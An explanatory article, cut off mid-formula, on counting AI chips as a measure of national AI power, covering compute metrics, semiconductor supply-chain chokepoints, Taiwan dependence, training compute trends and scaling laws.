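# AI chip counts as a measure of national AI power

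## Why would anyone measure a country's AI power by counting chips?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialized processors called AI accelerators, or AI chips. Few companies design these chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and the largest AI projects need hundreds of thousands of them. Governments and policy analysts therefore use the number of AI chips in a country, or their combined computing power, as a stand-in for the country's strength in AI. Older indices of national power counted steel output and soldiers in a similar way. The United States bases export controls on this measure, and other governments use it to set targets.

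In October 2025 Ha Jung-woo, the South Korean president's senior secretary for AI, told reporters that Korea had the third-largest AI infrastructure in the world "based on GPU volume". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea to officially launch 'two-track' strategy to develop text-based, physical AI models*, the country had about 65,000 GPUs and had just secured 260,000 more from the American chip designer Nvidia. The ranking apparently counted the new order, since NVIDIA (2025) announced the deal that same day and described the chips as still "to be deployed".

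China publishes its total as computing power. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) put it at 2,592 EFLOPS, or 2,592 quintillion calculations a second, at the end of September 2026. It also counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. The industry ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

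The bluntest American case for counting chips is *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (Alperovitch, 2026), April testimony to a House committee by the chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. Alperovitch argued that computing power decides the contest with China, and that a country's computing power depends on how many chips it has, how powerful each one is and how well they work together. He said talent, data and cash are not the binding constraint. Nvidia's chief executive uses the same measure. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, written for a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang (2026) said America should be first in line for the best chips and should be able to get "more of them than any other country". Neither witness is disinterested, since Alperovitch was arguing for tighter export controls and Huang sells the chips.

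The main objection is that chips are only an input. A country can own many chips without building good models, using those models or gaining an advantage over its rivals.

### What the chips do

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them, and using the model means multiplying large grids of numbers together. An AI accelerator performs thousands of these multiplications in parallel. Ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic, but *AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates that the same AI work costs tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips. Analysts therefore count accelerators and leave out the processors in phones and laptops.

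AI chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing enormous quantities of data and adjusting the model's weights to improve its predictions. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. A single training run takes far more calculation than a single answer, but popular models answer requests all day, so inference takes a lot of calculation in total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. In China, an official at a state research center told a conference covered by Xinhua that inference would account for 85 percent of the country's AI computing by 2030.

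"Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and also for the amount of calculation that a task uses. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A chip's speed is its FLOP/s, the number of such operations it can perform each second. The two meanings of compute fit together in a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

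Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. The chips together complete 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set that total as the threshold at which developers had to notify the government about a model.

A chip's speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits that store each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers will perform about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit ones. AI developers have learned to work with less precise numbers, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. National totals are ambiguous for the same reason.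 South China Morning Post's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) notes that the Chinese format counts simpler calculations than the Top500 ranking of supercomputers does, and so yields much higher figures. Xinhua gives no precision for its figure of 2,592 EFLOPS, so nobody can safely compare it with another country's.

Two other parts of the hardware, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and interconnect, determine how much of the rated speed a user gets. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly enough to keep it busy. It is also the most expensive component of an AI chip. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* shows Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts now use as a unit of account, with six HBM units around the processor. Interconnect is the wiring and switching through which chips exchange data. Training on a cluster,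 which is thousands of chips working as a single system, requires the chips to share intermediate results constantly, so poor networking leaves them waiting for one another. TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* lists longer training runs and lower GPU utilization as symptoms, and warns that the problem is hard to fix once the chips are in place.

### Four links from chips to power

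The reasoning behind the measure has four steps: chips provide compute, compute improves models, better and more widely used models give a state capability, and capability gives it power over others. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, makes nearly all of this argument when it claims that the compute a country or continent controls increasingly determines whether it can build advanced AI, deploy it at scale, capture the economic gains and keep its geopolitical leverage. Any of these steps can fail without changing the chip count.

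A country's chip count can overstate the compute it has in use. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and Epoch AI notes that chips sit in warehouses if the grid cannot power them. Working data centers also have unused capacity. China's industry ministry put the rack utilization rate of the country's computing facilities at 71.4 percent, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026), though that figure covers computing of every kind. Chinese companies also rent chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and possibly even Virginia, according to Feith's June *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). A count by territory credits those chips to the host country, while most of the benefit goes to China.

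The step from compute to better models has the most data behind it. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which show that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its compute, data and size grow. Developers have acted on this. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. But lower prediction error does not always bring a matching improvement on a particular task, and a better algorithm can get the same result from less compute. The historian Chris Miller (2025) raised this last possibility with a Senate committee, and replied that big technology firms in both countries keep investing heavily in compute. Their investment is good evidence that they believe compute matters, but weaker evidence that they are right. A developer that is behind can also avoid part of the expense through distillation,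 which means querying a rival's model many times and training a new model on the answers. Feith accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale.

Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, told a House committee in January 2026 that models now do more of their work at the inference stage, so the total computing power in a country is fast becoming a key determinant of what it can do, economically and militarily. This assumes that someone puts the chips to useful work. Private companies own most of them, and a chip count doesn't measure whether the army or the factories have adopted the models. The Chinese ministry reports adoption separately, and says that over 30 percent of manufacturers above a certain size use AI. A chip count also barely reflects some capabilities, such as specialized military AI, which Sastry and colleagues say may need little compute and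 still pose major risks.

Power over other countries is the last and least certain step. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* asserts that advanced compute enables "economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", and concludes that the United States should deny it to adversaries. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide to gain leverage over the rules for its use. Europe 2031 has a defensive version, in which foreign governments hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. But a large lead in advanced chips is worth less if using it provokes retaliation. Alperovitch, who thinks chips decide the race, also warned that China is on course to dominate the market for older, simpler chips, and could use that position to retaliate against American export controls.

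### Why chips and not data, talent or algorithms

AI development needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues compared how easily a government could govern each of these inputs by rating them on four properties. An input is detectable if outsiders can find it, excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and quantifiable if someone can measure it. Its supply chain is concentrated if a few suppliers control key steps of production.

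| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgments made to address a question about regulation. An input that is easy to count and control may not be the one that matters most, so anyone who counts chips because they are countable risks measuring the wrong input. Sastry and colleagues defend compute's importance separately, using the scaling evidence. They suggest using public information about compute to estimate what different states can do with AI, but they call the method coarse and describe training compute as only a high-level proxy for a model's capabilities.

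American witnesses add a reason specific to China. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and compute and "meaningfully lags only on compute". Feith lists similar Chinese strengths: engineers, energy, companies, and a government able to mobilize resources. If two rivals are about level on everything else, it is natural to measure the one input on which they differ. This reasoning does not apply to a country with plenty of chips and few engineers.

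Large AI data centers are hard to hide from satellites. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data center in Texas needs a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that tracks such sites through satellite images and public permits. In late 2025 it covered 13 sites in the United States, with computing power equal to about 2.5 million H100s, around 15 percent of the world total. Chinese sites can be estimated too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The method has limits, since most large data centers hold general-purpose computers, a determined state could build underground, and satellite images do not show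 which models are running inside.

Sastry and colleagues illustrate excludability by comparing chips with RSA, an encryption algorithm. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA in the 1970s and failed, because anyone can easily copy a published idea. In October 2022 the same government prohibited sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organizations. It could expect some success, because a chip is in one place at a time and whoever holds it can unplug it. The ban was only partly successful, though. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of compute into China through 2025. The uncertainty in that estimate also makes China's chips hard to count.

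Compute is quantifiable because chips have published specifications, and one figure can often be used to calculate another. For example, Sastry and colleagues estimate the power needs of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine needs over 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. Talent can't be calculated this way, because citation counts vary by field and favor older researchers. But a country's share of compute depends on the unit used. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 5 percent by chip performance and about 11 percent by electrical power. The share is higher by power because Chinese chips do less work per watt.

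The supply chain is concentrated in a few companies, which gives governments a place to intervene. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, so the Dutch government's export decisions affect who can make advanced chips anywhere. Concentration also makes it feasible to count the world's AI chips. Epoch AI added up the sales of five designers to reach its total of roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025.

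## Who makes the chips, and how concentrated is the supply?

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, goes through seven steps before it can run a model. Nvidia designs it in the United States, mostly with American software. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, prints it on silicon using Dutch machines and joins it to memory that usually comes from South Korea. Other Taiwanese companies then build it into servers. At some of these steps one company has no real rival, so a problem there can limit how many AI chips every country gets.

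### From design to server

Chip companies such as Texas Instruments once designed and manufactured their own chips. In the 1980s, according to the think tank CIRSD, the industry began to split into "fabless" companies, which only design chips, and foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs. Nvidia is fabless. Its purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are one sign of its lead in AI chips, since HBM has few other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's HBM at roughly 45 percent in early 2024 and over 75 percent by late 2025.

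The B300 has 208 billion transistors, far too many to place by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation software. Most of it comes from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned. Because the software has to match the foundry's process exactly, TSMC tests and certifies these companies' tools for each new process. A newcomer would need the same cooperation.

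TSMC needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to make the finest circuit patterns. ASML worked on the technology for about two decades before commercial chips made with it appeared in 2019. ASML itself relies on suppliers that nobody has replaced, such as the German company Zeiss, which polishes the machines' mirrors.

TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to a ranking by the research firm TrendForce cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second in the same ranking with 5.9 percent, and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). These shares cover everything from car chips to phone processors. For advanced processes alone, Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share at about 90 percent.

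Estimates of the share of chips made in Taiwan itself are less consistent. Insurance Journal (2026) says the island makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says about 90 percent. "Most advanced" has no fixed definition, and a broader one includes more factories outside Taiwan.

The finished piece of silicon, called a die, still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only three companies produce HBM in quantity. SK Hynix, the leader, and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 gigabytes of its earlier H200. As a result, by Epoch AI's estimate, memory made up 63 percent of what the large American designers spent on components in the last quarter of 2025, and processor dies only 13 percent.

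TSMC also packages the chips, using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) that sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the dies and the memory. TSMC fabricates the dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before.

Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron lead the last step, server assembly. Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods from January to August 2026, and *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that data-processing machines accounted for 33.5 percent. That is about $192 billion, though the category includes machines unrelated to AI. *Taiwan semiconductor supply chain* (Emberland, 2026) found that 94 percent of US GPU imports came from Taiwan as of January.

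There are few solid estimates of how long it would take to replace each of these suppliers. For TSMC, the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites figures from 20 months to about 15 years, so the replacement time is very uncertain. For the other steps, the best clue is usually how long a company has already taken to do something similar.

| Step | Leading supplier | Clue to replacement time |
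|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Google has used its own AI chips since 2015 and still buys Nvidia's |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US) | No good estimate |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML itself needed about two decades |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Estimates run from 20 months to about 15 years |
| HBM | SK Hynix (South Korea) | Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, even with three established makers |
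| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC raised its own capacity about fivefold in two years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn and others (Taiwan) | Probably the shortest, since these companies already have plants in several countries |

### What held back production in 2025

Processor dies are the hardest part of an AI chip to make, but they probably didn't limit how many AI chips reached the market in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and HBM that year, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor dies, or around 400,000 of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It inferred chip sales from financial reports, then used die sizes, yields and memory capacities to convert those sales into wafers, memory and packages. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, it repeated the calculation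 with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. The percentages alone don't prove this, because suppliers produce HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI, and AI chip designers would buy nearly all of them even if supply were plentiful. Better evidence is that all three HBM makers have effectively sold out. Epoch AI also cites reports that large customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the ASML machines to go in them, which companies don't usually do for a part they can easily get.

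Processor dies were different because phone and PC makers use the same production lines. An AI company that wanted more dies could outbid them instead of waiting for TSMC to build another factory.

The main bottleneck has also shifted from packaging, which was the tightest constraint from late 2024 to early 2025, to memory. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites TrendForce's projection of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. TrendForce expects the gap between packaging supply and demand to narrow from about 20 percent to about 10 percent during 2026. Dies may be the next bottleneck, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, where they compete for capacity with chips for the latest phones. AI chips were already helping to keep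 TSMC's most advanced lines full in the second quarter of 2026.

A forecast of national chip counts based on one component can be badly wrong. Someone who looked only at wafer capacity in 2025 would have thought the industry could make several times as many AI chips as it did.

### Why the leaders keep their lead

The most obvious barrier to making leading-edge chips is money. A factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and its owner has to start on the next one before the first has paid for itself. The Hoover Institution noted in 2023 that two major foundries, Taiwan's UMC and GlobalFoundries, had chosen not to compete at the leading edge. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could then make chips below 10 nanometers at commercial scale. TSMC's size now gives it the money to stay ahead. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $46.7 billion and a gross margin of 66.4 percent, according to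 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. The company has become more open about the bargaining power this gives it, according to supply-chain sources cited in Chen (2026), *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*.

Money alone wouldn't be enough, because of yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. A simple model assumes that defects land at random:

share of working dies = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

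Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of most other chips because AI dies are so large. If a die is 8 square centimeters, about the largest that current machines can print, 45 percent of dies work at a manufacturer with 0.1 defects per square centimeter. Only 9 percent work at a newcomer with 0.3. From a wafer with room for 65 such dies, the first manufacturer would get about 29 good ones and the newcomer about 6, even with identical equipment. Real yields are higher because designers build in spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, but the newcomer still pays far more per working chip.

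Reducing defects takes years of small adjustments, and much of what engineers learn in the process isn't written down. The forum post on Taiwan war timelines says a good part of TSMC's edge reportedly comes from its engineers and from what a few individuals know. Its author doubts China could get those people to cooperate after a war, even if it captured the factories.

Nvidia's main protection from competitors is its software. Developers have written programs for its chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since 2007, and much AI code now depends on it. A company that switches to another chip has to rewrite or at least retune that code. This matters less to a company like Google, which controls both its software and its data centers and can spread the cost of conversion over a very large number of chips.

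### Google's TPUs and other in-house chips

Google has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia's designs. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) calls its tensor processing unit (TPU) the most mature in-house AI chip among the large cloud companies. The American chip company Broadcom helps develop TPUs and ships them. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about three times the number of Nvidia chips in South Korea's large 2025 order.

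Those TPUs had the computing power of about 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. The number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, but the average TPU's computing power rose from about 2.1 H100s to 2.5. A raw chip count would have left out a large part of the increase in computing power.

Amazon also develops its own chips, called Trainium, in its Annapurna Labs, with help from outside partners such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. Meta and Microsoft have in-house chips too, but Epoch AI says they produce far fewer. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, along with the TPU 8i, which Broadcom's chief executive says is at least as good as Nvidia's Vera Rubin. He was speaking to investors, so the claim needs independent testing. The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*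 reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose 221 percent in a year and that only six customers accounted for most of the increase.

Alternatives to Nvidia's chips, such as Google's TPUs, make chip design less concentrated, but manufacturing, memory and packaging remain about as concentrated as before. TSMC makes Google's recent TPUs on its 5- and 3-nanometer processes, and they need the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging as Nvidia's chips. A country that bought TPUs to avoid depending on Nvidia would still depend on TSMC and SK Hynix.

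### Control over a single step

In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called the political side of this concentration "weaponized interdependence." They argued that global networks of trade and finance tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone gains from using the same ones. A state with legal authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries payment messages between banks, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

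AI chips suit the chokepoint strategy because no component can stand in for another. In simplified form:

finished chips = the smallest of (dies available, memory available, packaging available)

If a country has dies for 5 million chips and memory for 1 million, it can make 1 million chips. If another government cuts off the memory, the country can make none, regardless of how many dies it has. A component's price is a poor guide to how much power a government gets from controlling its supply. Dies account for only 13 percent of the total component cost, but the other components are useless without them.

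The United States has used this power over companies it doesn't own. It claims legal authority over some foreign products made with American technology, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. New American export controls effectively closed the Chinese market to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including HBM from Samsung, a South Korean company. But buyers who expect a ban can stock up beforehand. In December 2024 alone, before the controls closed the market, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI.

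A state's opponent may also hold a chokepoint. China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In *Chained to China* (2025), the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, points to Chinese circuit boards in electronics sold all over the world and warns that older types of chip could be the next dependency. Every cutoff also gives the target a reason to build its own version. Whether that works depends on the production step, and for EUV lithography it could take a very long time.

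### Headquarters and factories

Which country "has" a step in the supply chain depends on whether one counts where the companies are based or where production takes place. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to data center capacity. For each country, it records separately which elements its companies supply and which are produced on its territory. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine elements, but Switzerland hosts production of only one. Vietnam's companies supply one element, while its territory hosts production of four, including chip assembly and testing, which is mostly foreign-owned there.

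The distinction matters because a government can usually give legal orders to a company based in its country, even if the factories are abroad, while a blockade or an earthquake disrupts production where the factories are. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's base nor the location of its factories proves government control. Their tally also gives every element equal weight, so ASML's monopoly on EUV machines adds no more to the Dutch total than an element that a dozen countries supply. The tally shows how broad a country's role is but gives little indication of how much other countries depend on it.

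American chipmakers' supplies look less secure when counted by factory location than by supplier headquarters. The chipmakers buy 95 percent of their equipment and materials, about $27 billion a year, from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan. Only 68 percent comes from factories in those places, according to a trade association study covered in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). About $7 billion a year of supplies is therefore sold by these companies but made elsewhere. Ruberry's report puts the share that originates in China at more than 5 percent.

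Trade figures can mislead in the other direction. Hillrichs and Wölfl (2025), in *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, find that Taiwan, China and South Korea have dominated exports of finished chips since the early 2010s, though the leader varies by type of chip. China is among them partly because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories there.

Governments tend to overlook the middle of the chain. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and found that a third of all references concerned four elements: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules for hosting data, and national datasets. The documents never mentioned about 46 other elements, a third of the total.

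### If Taiwan stopped shipping

A war, a blockade or a major earthquake could interrupt several steps in the supply chain at once, because Taiwan leads in fabrication, packaging and server assembly. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise held that year at the research organization RAND. US officials, congressional representatives and people from industries that use chips worked through a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. The participants found generally no good short-term options for dealing with the loss of supply.

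Estimates of the economic damage vary with what they count. Insurance Journal puts the annual output of industries that use chips directly at almost $6 trillion, or 5.3 percent of the world's value added. That figure is closer to a ceiling on the direct loss than a forecast. A US trade commission working paper, cited by ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, calculated that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59 percent. This is an average, however, and nobody outside Taiwan could supply enough B300s even at double the old price.

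In October 2026 Epoch AI published a model and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The model covers both a Taiwan shock and a broader decoupling. It includes indirect dependence by following chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A carmaker, for example, buys some chips itself, but it also buys brakes, radios and seats from suppliers that bought chips, and it has to stop work if any of those parts fail to arrive. The result for China is plausible because the country assembles so much of the world's electronics.

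The 2.7 figure describes dependence on semiconductors in general, so it doesn't show that China's AI would suffer more than America's. For AI chips alone, the reverse could well be true, because American companies buy most of the world's advanced accelerators and get nearly all of them through Taiwan, while China has been forced to make more of its own. The forum post predicts that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production less than Taiwanese production, unless someone bombs the Chinese factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's suppliers, and that Washington should use this to persuade both Beijing and the American public that Taiwan's stability matters.

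New factories outside Taiwan will reduce the risk slowly. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the American chip industry's trade association expected planned investment to give the United States almost 30 percent of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometers by 2032. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, a goal Taiwan has called "impossible". A factory in Arizona still depends on Taiwan if its wafers have to go there for packaging, as TSMC's first American-made Blackwell wafers did in 2025.

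If the supply were cut off, chips already in data centers would keep running, so no country's chip count would drop immediately, but it would stop growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past 12 months.

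## How does more computing power make AI more capable?

AI companies use their chips to train models, to test ways of training better ones, and to run the finished models. More chips help with all three, but not equally. A company with ten times the chips can answer about ten times as many requests, but using ten times as much computation to train its next model makes that model's predictions only modestly better.

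### What the labs do with their chips

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the training software strengthens the behavior that led to success. The final training run produces the model a company releases.

Final training runs take up less than half of the R&D compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

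| Company | Period | Spending on compute for R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to trying out ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the companies never released. The final runs' share of computation is probably higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question.

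Inference takes much of the remaining compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. If final runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used about 5 percent of the company's compute. Anthropic put a larger share into development. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Epoch AI cites a report that $4.1 billion, or about 60 percent, went on training models.

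Until about 2024, extra inference compute mostly meant more users or faster replies. It can now also improve the answers, because reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they reply. Each token takes roughly two operations for every parameter, or weight, that the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer, and 10¹⁶ if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Memory often limits the speed before arithmetic does. Extra reasoning can partly make up for a weaker model. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched its successor GPT-5 on coding and science tests when o3 used about three times as many tokens.

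A company can also run many copies of a model at once as agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. One agent might search for a bug while a hundred others try different fixes. This works best if the task splits into parts, or if a computer can easily check the answers so that people don't have to review each one.

Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster at about the time labs scaled up reinforcement learning and inference. One of its four measures, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, so extra inference may not help much. Labs also made several changes within a few months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

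### How large a training run is

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilization (the share of that speed they achieve) and how long they run. For example, 100,000 H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month at 40 percent utilization. The largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate in mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same chips nearly five months. Stanford HAI (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training duration for several of their biggest systems, so there may well be larger runs.

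Utilization greatly affects the result. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. At those rates, 100,000 H800s would perform between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. For RL they assume 20 percent or less, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. As labs shift compute from pretraining to RL, the same chips perform fewer operations.

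Training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examines the machines behind this growth, using a dataset of about 500 systems. The speed of the leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, because the number of chips in them and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year.

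Longer training runs explain part of the gap between 2.5 and five. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives 3.5. Lower numerical precision probably explains some of the rest. Training time can't keep growing for long, though. A developer planning a run of more than about nine months would usually do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. After that, developers will need more or faster chips to sustain the same growth rate.

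The computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The world's supply is growing more slowly. New capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown.

The largest developers' computing power has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's rose about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated this from the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power OpenAI said it used and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave almost the same answer, 1.64 million, so the estimate is fairly solid. OpenAI was using only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute, and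 Epoch AI thinks the five leading developers together used less than half. They have room to keep growing faster than the total for a few more years, but not indefinitely.

### Scaling laws

Developers spend this much on training because they can partly predict the results. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. Loss followed a power law as they increased the compute, the data or the number of parameters, so every tenfold increase in compute reduced it by the same percentage.

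Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that the amount of training data should grow about as fast as the model. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model four times as large that had used about the same compute, because DeepMind divided the compute better between model size and data.

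Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, with one shrinking as the model gets larger and the other as it gets more data.

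Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a fixed amount of compute forces a choice between a larger model and more data. If the developer makes the best choice, the two exponents combine into one:

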